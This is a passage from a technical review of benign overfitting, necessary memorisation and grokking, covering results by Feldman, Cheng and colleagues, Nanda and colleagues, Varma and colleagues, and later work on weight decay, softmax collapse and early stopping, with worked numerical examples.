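A fit to noisy labels can also change from catastrophic to benign during a single run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, prove this for data in four clusters arranged like the corners of a square. Opposite corners belong to the same class, so no flat boundary does better than chance. A small constant fraction of the training labels are flipped. The network has two layers, and gradient descent trains only the first.

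After one training step, the network classifies every training example as labelled, including those with flipped labels, but gets only about half of new cases right. At this point it behaves like a linear classifier that compares an input with the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). The inputs have so many dimensions that any two training examples are almost at right angles. A training input therefore matches mainly its own term in the sum, and the classifier returns that input's label. A new input has no term of its own, and a linear rule cannot separate the classes.

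Over the next steps, the first-layer units gradually line up with the cluster centres of one class or the other. The error on new cases falls almost to zero while the network still fits every flipped label. If training had stopped as soon as training accuracy reached 100%, the network would have done no better than chance on new cases.

The proof covers only the first √n steps, so it does not show whether the good solution lasts. It also requires the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the square of the number of examples. Xu and colleagues point out that Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett had earlier studied the same kind of data with the clusters further apart. There, an early-stopped network learned the four-cluster rule without fitting the noise. It classified new cases perfectly while its training error stayed near the share of flipped labels. The catastrophic phase therefore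 depends on the strength of the signal and is not always needed to learn the rule.

### Required: rare cases

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some data the best possible learner has to memorise. Many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species in different poses, light and surroundings. A training set drawn from such data will contain many kinds exactly once.

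Suppose a kind of case appears once in the training data and makes up about 1/n of all cases. If the learner stores that example's label, it will probably get later cases of that kind right, which improves its accuracy by about 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, storing the label gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from one example how rare the kind is. When enough of the data comes from kinds with frequencies around 1/n, the best policy is to store the labels of all such single examples, including the useless ones.

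Feldman's theorem implies that when a training example is the only one of its kind, failing to fit it adds τ_1 to a learner's error, compared with the best possible learner. Here τ_1 is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it occurs exactly once in the training set. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution), and the training set has n = 50,000 examples. Then τ_1 is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples instead of fitting them gets nine in ten wrong. This raises its error by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the best possible error of about 15%.

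In the basic version of the model, all labels are correct. With noisy labels, the learner should still memorise the label of a one-off example if that label is more likely to be right than any alternative. But when a kind of example occurs many times and one label disagrees with the rest, the others show what it should have been, so fitting it is unnecessary and can do harm. By this argument, a learner must memorise some wrong labels but doesn't have to interpolate.

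The argument also assumes that the learner cannot infer the label of an unfamiliar kind from the other kinds. This is reasonable for bird species but false for sums, because a network that has learned to add gets rare sums right without storing them. Memorisation is therefore necessary in Feldman's sense only for rare cases that no learnable rule covers.

Measuring this on real data requires a definition of memorisation for a single example. Feldman defines it as the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its training label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated this score by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training set, so each example was included for some networks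 and left out for others.

About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The memorised examples therefore helped accuracy somewhat more than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image noticeably raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of those were paired with only one training image. The two images in most pairs looked alike, as Feldman's account predicts.

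This is good evidence that networks rely on single rare examples, but less direct evidence that they need to fit those examples, because removing an example takes away everything the network could learn from it. A stricter test would keep the example in the training set but prevent the network from fitting its label closely.

### Required: low noise and few examples

Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, find a need for close fitting in a setting without rare kinds. They consider linear regression with γ times as many weights as examples, where γ is greater than 1. The inputs vary equally in all directions, and the true weights are random with no preferred direction. The signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ². As the dataset grows with γ fixed, they ask how large the training error can be before prediction suffers. For small noise the threshold is about

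σ⁴ / (σ² + 1 − 1/γ)

With σ² = 0.1 and γ = 2, this is 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017. The exact expression gives 0.015. The true weights would have a training error of 0.1, so the best estimator's training error has to be about six times lower, and most of what it fits below 0.1 is noise.

This happens because each observation is mostly signal. One can combine the training targets into n uncorrelated quantities, each with signal of variance s and noise of variance σ². The best estimate keeps a fraction s/(s + σ²) of each quantity, which leaves an average squared residual of σ⁴/(s + σ²). When s is 1 and σ² is 0.1, the fraction is 91% and the average squared residual is about 0.009. Averaging σ⁴/(s + σ²) over the actual distribution of s gives the threshold. The estimator cannot separate signal from noise within a single quantity, so fitting nearly all of the signal means fitting nearly all of the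 noise too.

This optimum is ridge regression, not exact interpolation. For σ² = 0.1 and γ = 2, the limiting formulas give the following errors, where prediction error leaves out the noise in new targets:

| Estimator | Training error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interpolation (smallest norm) | 0 | 0.600 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.015 | 0.574 |
| Ridge with about four times that penalty | 0.10 | 0.612 |
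| Always predicting zero | 1.10 | 1.000 |

A ridge penalty that holds the training error at the noise level does slightly worse than fitting the training data exactly, and both do worse than the right amount of shrinkage. These differences are small compared with the error that all three share, which arises because the dataset is too small to provide any information about half of the directions in weight space. Cheng and colleagues extend the result to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, but their bound weakens as the variation becomes more unequal and is eventually uninformative. Their extension does not cover classification.

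### Why the theorems do not contradict one another

The infinite loss that Wu and colleagues find depends on the logistic loss, under which the weights never stop growing. Squared loss has a finite target, so the weights in Bartlett and colleagues' problem converge. The two results are closer on error rates than they look. Wu and colleagues' lower bound applies to problems with about n · ln n directions, so the effective rank R_k* cannot be larger than that. The noise term n/R_k* in Bartlett and colleagues' formula is then at least about 1/ln n. Both this bound and Wu and colleagues' go to zero, but far too slowly to help with any realistic dataset. The comparison is only an analogy, since one problem is regression and the other is classification.

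The noise level alone can determine whether fitting noisy data helps or harms. If σ² in Cheng and colleagues' problem rises from 0.1 to 1, with γ still 2, the best ridge estimator has a training error of 0.56, more than half the noise variance, and a prediction error of 0.78. Exact interpolation has a prediction error of 1.5, which is worse than always predicting zero. Wu and colleagues assume a constant amount of label noise, while Feldman's basic model has none.

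The geometry of the data determines where a model can store noise. Bartlett and colleagues' result requires the signal to lie in a few strong directions, with far more weak directions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues keep the dimension fixed while the number of examples grows, which eventually leaves no room to store noise with little harm to predictions. In Cheng and colleagues' problem, all directions are equally strong and contain signal, so r_0/n equals γ and overfitting is not benign.

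That last case also shows that the theorems use different standards. Overfitting is benign if the model predicts almost as well as the true rule. Feldman compares a learner with the best that anyone could do from the same data, as do Cheng and colleagues. Even the best may be poor, so an exact or nearly exact fit can be close to the best available choice without being benign.

"Required" in these last two results describes how closely the final model fits its training data. Neither theorem involves training time or implies that a model must first overfit and then recover. One can compute the ridge solution in a single calculation. Gradient descent can also come close to it, because the signal has no preferred direction and Ali and colleagues' bound for the best stopping time applies. Early stopping is therefore compatible with the close fit that Cheng and colleagues require, as long as the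 stopping rule follows prediction error on held-out data. A rule that ended training once the training error fell to the noise level would stop too soon.

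## Grokking and the algorithm that replaces memorised answers

The models in the last section's theorems keep whatever noise they have fitted. By contrast, some small networks trained on arithmetic first memorise the answers in their training set and then, much later, replace them with a procedure that works out any answer. Researchers have reconstructed this procedure in detail for one task, so we can compare when it forms with when early stopping would have ended training.

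The tasks use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed value, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2.

### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in the gaps in tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained the network on a random half of these and used the rest for validation.

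The network fitted its training set almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell again.

An early stopping rule based on validation loss would therefore have selected the network from around step 100, which could not yet divide. The rule would have needed a patience of about 100,000 steps to get past the rise in loss, over a hundred times as long as the network took to fit its training data. Using validation accuracy instead would have worked little better, because it stayed near chance (about 1%) for most of that time.

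This run is an extreme case. Power and colleagues left out weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also found that the delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest size that let a network generalise at all. With larger training sets, validation accuracy lagged less behind training accuracy.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" reports an experiment in which networks learned to compose permutations of five objects from part of the full table of answers. When the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. If that rate holds across the range, a network trained on 25% of the table needs five to eight times as many steps as one trained on 30%.

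A long plateau does not always end in generalisation. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 only memorised the training examples, even when the training set contained 95% of the table. Those runs lasted 100,000 steps, so they don't rule out generalisation later in training.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. They trained a single-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the whole training set at every step, so each step was one epoch. The network fitted the training set early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

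The algorithm turns addition into rotation. One can picture the numbers from 0 to 112 placed around a circle. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. As a increases, these values trace out waves. To add a and b, the network combines their waves using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

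sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so the sum wraps around automatically. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

For a small example, take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of the number 2 on the circle. The scores are as follows:

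| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency makes the right answer stand out more, because both waves peak together only at that answer. This matters more when the modulus is 113. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14 alone, the answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. When all five waves are added with equal weight, that answer scores 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

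Nanda and colleagues tested this description by interfering with the network. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. When they blocked the ten signals that the algorithm uses, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. This is unusually strong evidence that a network has learned an abstraction, because Nanda and colleagues identified the circuit and showed that the answers depend on it.

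### Progress while test accuracy is flat

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it earlier in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its outputs, so it falls as the circuit gets better at adding. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing those five frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects a network that relies on memory. The excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead.

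The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from stored answers to the adding circuit, but the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. The sum of the squared weights falls in this phase, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change. In the clean-up phase, weight decay removes most of what remains of the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumps only then.

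For about 8,000 epochs, the network appeared to be overfitting while it was building the general solution. Stopping training at epoch 5,000 because test performance was flat would have discarded a partly built circuit. Memorisation came first, but that does not show that the circuit needed the memorised answers to form.

Researchers could compute these measures only in hindsight, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes this as how researchers usually construct such measures, and grokking as the controlled setting where they have demonstrated them most completely. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, so whether internal measures can help decide when to stop training is a further question.

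### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

If the network already answers every training example correctly, it is not obvious why it should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general method costs less. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

cross-entropy + (α/2) · (sum of the squared weights)

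where α is the strength of the weight decay. Once every training example is right, growing weights still lower the first term by making the network's scores larger, but they raise the second. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large scores with smaller weights. When a memorising and a general circuit both fit the training data, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

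Grokking then requires a general circuit alongside a memorising one, and the general circuit must be more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation from two fixed lookup tables, a general one with correct answers for new cases and a memorising one with wrong answers, and let gradient descent adjust how strongly each contributed. When the general table was more efficient and learned more slowly, test loss fell after a delay. Test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables were learned at the same speed.

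Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a circuit that adds can handle new examples without growing. Suppose that, to reach a given level of confidence, the memorising circuit needs one unit of squared weight per training example and the adding circuit needs 1,000 units in total. Memorising then needs less squared weight with 500 examples, and adding needs less with 3,000. They need the same amount at 1,000 examples, the break-even point that Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not move this point.

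They checked the basic assumption on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels. For a given score, these networks needed larger weights when the training set was larger. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm needed weights of the same size however large the training set was. Efficiency varied a good deal with the random starting weights, so the critical size differs somewhat from run to run.

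The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full table until it added perfectly, then continued training on only part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy eventually collapsed to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking". Above that size, the network kept its ability to add. As predicted, the threshold was sharp and almost identical for different strengths of weight decay. The need to learn something new did not cause the collapse, since the network already answered every example in the reduced set correctly. The network went back to memorising because, with so few examples, memorising required smaller weights than adding.

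Near the critical size, a network may end up using both circuits, which would give middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this "semi-grokking", and note that their theory allows it but does not strictly require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, and one run they show in detail settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training, so semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking.

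The main gap in this account is that it relies on weight decay, which the original division experiment did not use. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has its own, weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. The slow drift towards the widest-margin boundary in Soudry and colleagues' theorem is one example of such a bias. This extra bias would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker, but Varma and colleagues do not test it. They also leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

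### Between immediate learning and memorisation

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, looked at which training settings produce a delay. They classified each run by when it passed 90% accuracy:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
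| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Most of their experiments used a simplified network with two parts. The first learns a position for each number, and the second, the decoder, turns the sum of two positions into an answer. They varied the decoder's learning rate (the step size) and weight decay, and mapped the results in three phase diagrams, two for versions of addition and one for a task on permutations. In all three, the grokking region lay between the regions for comprehension and memorisation. A decoder that learns quickly and has plenty of capacity can fit the training answers before the positions become orderly.

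They conclude that grokking seems to be an undesirable result of poorly chosen settings. This fits their finding that weight decay on a transformer's decoder made generalisation come much earlier. It also fits the results of *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which removed the delay on arithmetic tasks altogether. However, the border between grokking and memorisation depends partly on definition. Power and colleagues' division run would count as memorisation here, because its validation accuracy was still low at step 100,000.

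The simplified network also suggests why generalisation requires a minimum amount of data. Suppose the network has learned 6 + 8 = 14. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will answer 5 + 9 correctly without having seen it. Whenever two sums in the training set have the same answer, training pushes the positions of the numbers in each sum to add up to the same point. With enough of these matches, the numbers have to lie on an evenly spaced line, and the network then gets every sum right. For the numbers 0 to 9, this happened once the training set contained about 40% of all possible sums.

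Just above that threshold, the line takes a long time to form. Liu and colleagues approximate this process with an equation in which each part of the arrangement settles at a rate given by an eigenvalue, as each direction does in linear regression. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue sets the overall time. This eigenvalue grows with the size of the training set, so the line forms faster when there is more data. The approximation reproduces the trend in their trained networks but not the exact times. Varma and colleagues object that such a theory cannot explain semi-grokking, and argue that the relative efficiency of the two circuits is what matters on more typical tasks.

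*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) gives similar diagrams for tables of x to the power y, with moduli from 97 to 1,997. Each diagram covers a range of learning rates and weight decay strengths. As the modulus and table grew, settings that led to memorisation became rarer and eventually disappeared, while comprehension became more common. Grokking appeared mainly at intermediate sizes. The paper's criteria differ slightly from those in the table above, but grokking is again an intermediate case.

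### How the delay depends on the settings

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how four settings affect the time to generalise. The study covers 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those 297, Kataria fitted the formula

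T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where T is the number of steps until test accuracy passes 95%, H is the width of the network, D is the share of the table used for training, η is the learning rate, and λ here is the strength of weight decay. The exponents have the following practical meaning:

| Setting | Range tested | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the table (D) | 30–97% | Generalises 4.1 times as fast |
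| Weight decay (λ) | 0.1–3 | 1.6 times as fast |
| Learning rate (η) | 0.001–0.03 | 1.4 times as fast |
| Width (H) | 128–512 | 1.2 times as fast |

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T. Allowing for interactions between settings and differences between the two tasks raises this to 82%. One interaction is that weight decay matters less when there is more data. The formula fits well enough to rank the settings within the range tested, but individual runs can differ considerably from its predictions. The exponent for width has the largest relative uncertainty because it is based on only three widths.

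Extending the formula to smaller training sets would be risky. It implies that reducing the training share from 30% to 29% lengthens the time to generalise by about 7%. Power and colleagues found that each percentage point removed in that region lengthened it by 40–50%, though for a different task and type of network. A power law has no minimum dataset size, so it probably breaks down near the point where generalisation becomes impossible. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised by the end, which may make some effects look smaller than they are. A separate analysis that included those runs found effects in the same directions.

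Kataria also reports a sharp boundary in weight decay. At strengths of 1 or more, nearly all runs generalised, but at 0.1 fewer than 60% did. Kataria conjectures that below the boundary, memorisation is stable however long training lasts. Runs of 150,000 steps cannot establish this, and the original division network eventually generalised without any weight decay. The range of delays is more useful for choosing an early-stopping patience. The gap between fitting the training set and generalising varied from 100 steps to more than 100,000, so a patience that suits one set-up may be far too short for another, even on the same task.

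### Training far past the transition

A network that has grokked may later lose its general solution. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, repeated two standard grokking experiments but trained for up to ten million steps. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST images, starting from unusually large weights and without weight decay. Its test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and then fell to about 50%. The other, a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, averaged 97% test accuracy after it had grokked and 68% later in training. Both networks still answered every training example correctly.

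Prakash and Martin call this "anti-grokking". Unlike ungrokking, it happens without a change to the training data. Both networks kept much of their ability, although the abstract describes a collapse "back to chance", which would be 10% accuracy for digits and below 1% for addition modulo 113. The drop is still large, and the final network is much worse than the best one from the same run. Saving the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would avoid this loss, if training had continued long enough to reach the peak.

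The proposed warning sign requires only the network's weights, with no test data. Prakash and Martin randomly shuffle a layer's weights and calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix multiplied by its transpose. For weights of ordinary sizes, random matrix theory gives an upper limit for these eigenvalues. They call an eigenvalue far above this limit a "correlation trap". Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so a trap has to come from the sizes of the weights. Prakash and Martin prove that one sufficiently large weight is enough to cause a trap. After the collapse, the first layer of the digit network contained a weight of about −14.8, far outside the earlier range.

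They found no traps in either network before the transition or at peak accuracy. After the collapse, the digit network had an average of 7.5 traps in its first layer and one in its second, and the adding network had about five per layer. A second indicator, which describes how the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled weights are distributed, fell after the collapse in the digit network but rose in the adding network.

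After the collapse, the adding network still used the same main frequencies, but the strongest one's share of the signal in the network's representation of the numbers had dropped to about a tenth of its earlier value, and many other frequencies had appeared. This suggests that the general circuit was still present but obscured by other signals. In the digit network, the dominant pattern in the first layer changed from a smooth ring to something like the digit 8, which Prakash and Martin interpret as memorisation of particular training examples.

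A small amount of weight decay mostly prevented the collapse in the digit network, whose test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level. Three traps still appeared in the network's first two layers, so traps do not reliably indicate how much accuracy a network has lost. The evidence comes from only two small tasks, and Martin develops the software that detects the traps, so independent replication would be valuable.

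## Whether memorisation has to come first

In the grokking runs above, the networks memorised their training answers long before they could answer new cases. Memorising might help the general rule form, for example by giving weight decay a working solution to simplify. Memorising and learning the rule might instead be separate processes, with memorising the faster. Or memorising might delay the rule, which would then form sooner if the network could not memorise. To distinguish these accounts, researchers have shortened or removed the overfitting phase and checked whether the general rule still appears.

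### Smaller starting weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute grokking to starting weights that are too large. They removed the delay on arithmetic tasks, and they produced grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews by making the starting weights larger than usual.

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) used the same method, multiplying the starting weights by a constant while keeping the data, network and regularisation the same. One task was addition modulo 113, with 70% of the addition table used for training. The other was to sort snapshots of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic "spins" that each point up or down, into ordered and disordered ones. They count a run as grokking if the delay between fitting the training set and generalising is longer than the time taken to fit it. By this definition, grokking began at a multiplier of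 about 0.4 for addition and about 3 for the Ising task. With smaller multipliers, the networks generalised on both tasks after a short delay or none.

A common explanation of grokking is a change from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the weights change very little relative to their starting size, so the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. This can happen when the weights start large, because tiny relative changes are then enough to fit the training set. In rich training, the features change too. On this account, a network that groks first fits the training set with its initial features, and generalises only once it has learned better ones. Small starting weights let the network skip the lazy stage.

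Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) linked grokking to the change from lazy to rich training. They showed that grokking can happen without regularisation in shallow networks with squared loss, as *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that some networks trained with weight decay make this change sharply, but *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) points out that their theorem does not by itself imply grokking.

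The size of the starting weights probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, still found a delay on addition modulo 113 after carefully tuning that size.

### Blocking growth that teaches the network nothing

A network that has fitted its training set can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs. If it has L layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c typically multiplies every output by c^L. Prieto and colleagues found that soon after a network had fitted its training set, its updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

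Without weight decay, this growth can stop learning altogether. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 gives exactly 1. A wrong answer whose score is about 16 below the right answer's therefore has no effect on the total. When this is true of every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer no longer contributes to the gradient.

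Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their networks without weight decay, test accuracy on modular addition stopped improving when the collapse began. It began later with 64-bit arithmetic and earlier with smaller training sets, sometimes before test accuracy had improved at all.

One of their remedies, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. It turns a score x into x + 1 if x is zero or higher and into 1/(1 − x) if x is negative, then divides each result by the total to get the probabilities. For scores of 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about 2 × 10^17, while the StableMax values, 21 and 1/21, differ by a factor of 441. When trained on 40% of the addition table without weight decay, a network that had stayed at chance level with softmax grokked with StableMax.

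The weights of the StableMax network grew substantially as it generalised. In Kataria's networks, which used weight decay, the weights shrank steadily during the transition. The shrinkage therefore seems to result from weight decay, and generalisation doesn't seem to require it. This also counts against the idea that weight decay has to simplify a memorised solution before a rule can form.

StableMax makes grokking possible without weight decay but does not remove the delay. For that, Prieto and colleagues designed ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), which works as follows:

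1. Compute the gradient g of the loss as usual.
2. Find the part of g that lies along the current weights w, which is (w·g / w·w) · w.
3. Subtract this part from g.
4. Update the weights with what remains.

For example, if the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1), the part along the weights is (−1.2, −1.6), and subtracting it leaves (−0.8, 0.6). A small step in the remaining direction turns the weight vector but hardly changes its length.

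A transformer that learned subtraction modulo 113 with this method reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting. Nanda and colleagues' similar transformer needed about 10,000 steps to learn addition, though it trained on a smaller share of the addition table. According to Prieto and colleagues, a network with weight decay generalises late because it first lowers its loss by increasing its weights. The useful parts of the gradient dominate only once the penalty on larger weights cancels this reduction in loss. If they are right, the overfitting phase contributes nothing to learning the general rule in these tasks.

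Other methods may shorten the delay further. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compares its own method, GrokAlign, with ⊥Grad and Grokfast, which amplifies certain parts of the gradient. In tests on modular addition, handwritten digits and two logical tasks, GrokAlign shortened the delay the most.

### Changing how the network sees its inputs

Whether a network memorises first can also depend on how its inputs represent the task. Xu, Ni and colleagues trained a network on a quarter of the table for addition modulo 113, using four different ways to represent each number:

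| Representation | What it tells the network about the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot (a separate input for each number) | Nothing | Long delay |
| OpenAI text embedding | General information | Long delay |
| Binary digits | Their order | Steady improvement |
| Cosines and sines at several frequencies | Their positions on circles, as in the addition algorithm | No delay |

They also measured how much the networks' features changed during training, and found similar changes with all four representations. If the move from lazy to rich training were the only cause of the delay, one would expect the amount of change to differ between the networks with a delay and those without.

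Xu, Ni and colleagues conclude that a representation with information about the task allows a network to generalise without delay. Prieto and colleagues attribute a similar result to shorter codes, which they say make the training examples harder to memorise. They gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which contains no information about its value, and training and test accuracy again rose together. This favours their explanation, at least for that experiment, because the random codes removed the delay without helping the network with addition.

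Good representations are hard to design by hand. Representing numbers as binary digits, for instance, does not remove the sudden jump in modular multiplication. Xu, Ni and colleagues therefore propose GrokTransfer, which takes a representation from a smaller network. They train the small network until it does noticeably better than chance on the validation set, then copy its table of learned input representations, A. They start the large network with A multiplied by a random matrix B, which converts the representations to the size the large network needs, and then train both A and B.

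Xu, Ni and colleagues tested this on a version of the four-cluster data described earlier, without wrong labels. Each input has 80,000 coordinates, of which only two determine the class. The other coordinates are small, but together they make up about 99% of the input's squared length. A network with 2,048 hidden units fitted its 400 training examples by epoch 5 but began to generalise only around epoch 80. A network with three hidden units reached about 75% accuracy, which is the most it can achieve because the task has four patterns and needs a unit for each. Its three units had picked out three of the four patterns. Xu, Ni and colleagues prove that, with the small network's representation and under mild assumptions, the large network can learn the task in a single step.

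The large network therefore does not need an overfitting phase of its own. But the three-unit network's accuracy jumped suddenly near epoch 100, so one could argue that GrokTransfer only moves the delay to a smaller network. The random codes are better evidence because they involved no earlier network.

### A race between memorising and generalising

If a network memorises first only because memorising is easier, we should be able to predict when this will happen from how quickly it memorises and how quickly it generalises. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime number. To measure how quickly each size memorises, they trained it on random labels that took just as many bits to store. They measured the time to generalise on the division task itself.

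Larger networks memorised much faster. The time depended mainly on how much of a network's storage capacity the dataset would fill, which they estimated at 0.785 bits per weight. If f is the filled fraction, the number of epochs needed to memorise was about

12 · e^(11.1 f)

for values of f between 0.02 and 0.51. This gives about 37 epochs when the dataset fills a tenth of the capacity and about 1,000 when it fills four tenths. The time to generalise fell less steeply with size.

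Small networks therefore generalised before they could memorise, and showed no delay. Some of them had more than enough capacity to store the whole training set, so having that capacity is not enough to cause grokking. Grokking became consistent, with a delay in all ten runs, near the network size at which memorising became faster than generalising.

Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that no size of network would grok consistently once the modulus exceeded about 168, and none of the sizes they tested did at moduli of 197 and 199. This fits the maps in "Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking", where settings that led to memorisation became rarer as the table grew.

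Networks may partly memorise during the division runs, so the measured time to generalise may not reflect generalisation alone. Even so, the smaller networks learned division without an overfitting phase, so memorisation is not a necessary step towards learning that rule, although it comes first when it is faster than generalisation.

### How memorising can slow the general rule

Memorising can also slow down the learning of the general rule. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows how in a simple model. Each input contains one "core" feature, a weak signal that always gives the right class, and d "nuisance" features that are pure noise. With enough nuisance features, the model can quickly fit most of the n training labels through chance correlations, but it learns the core feature slowly because the signal is weak.

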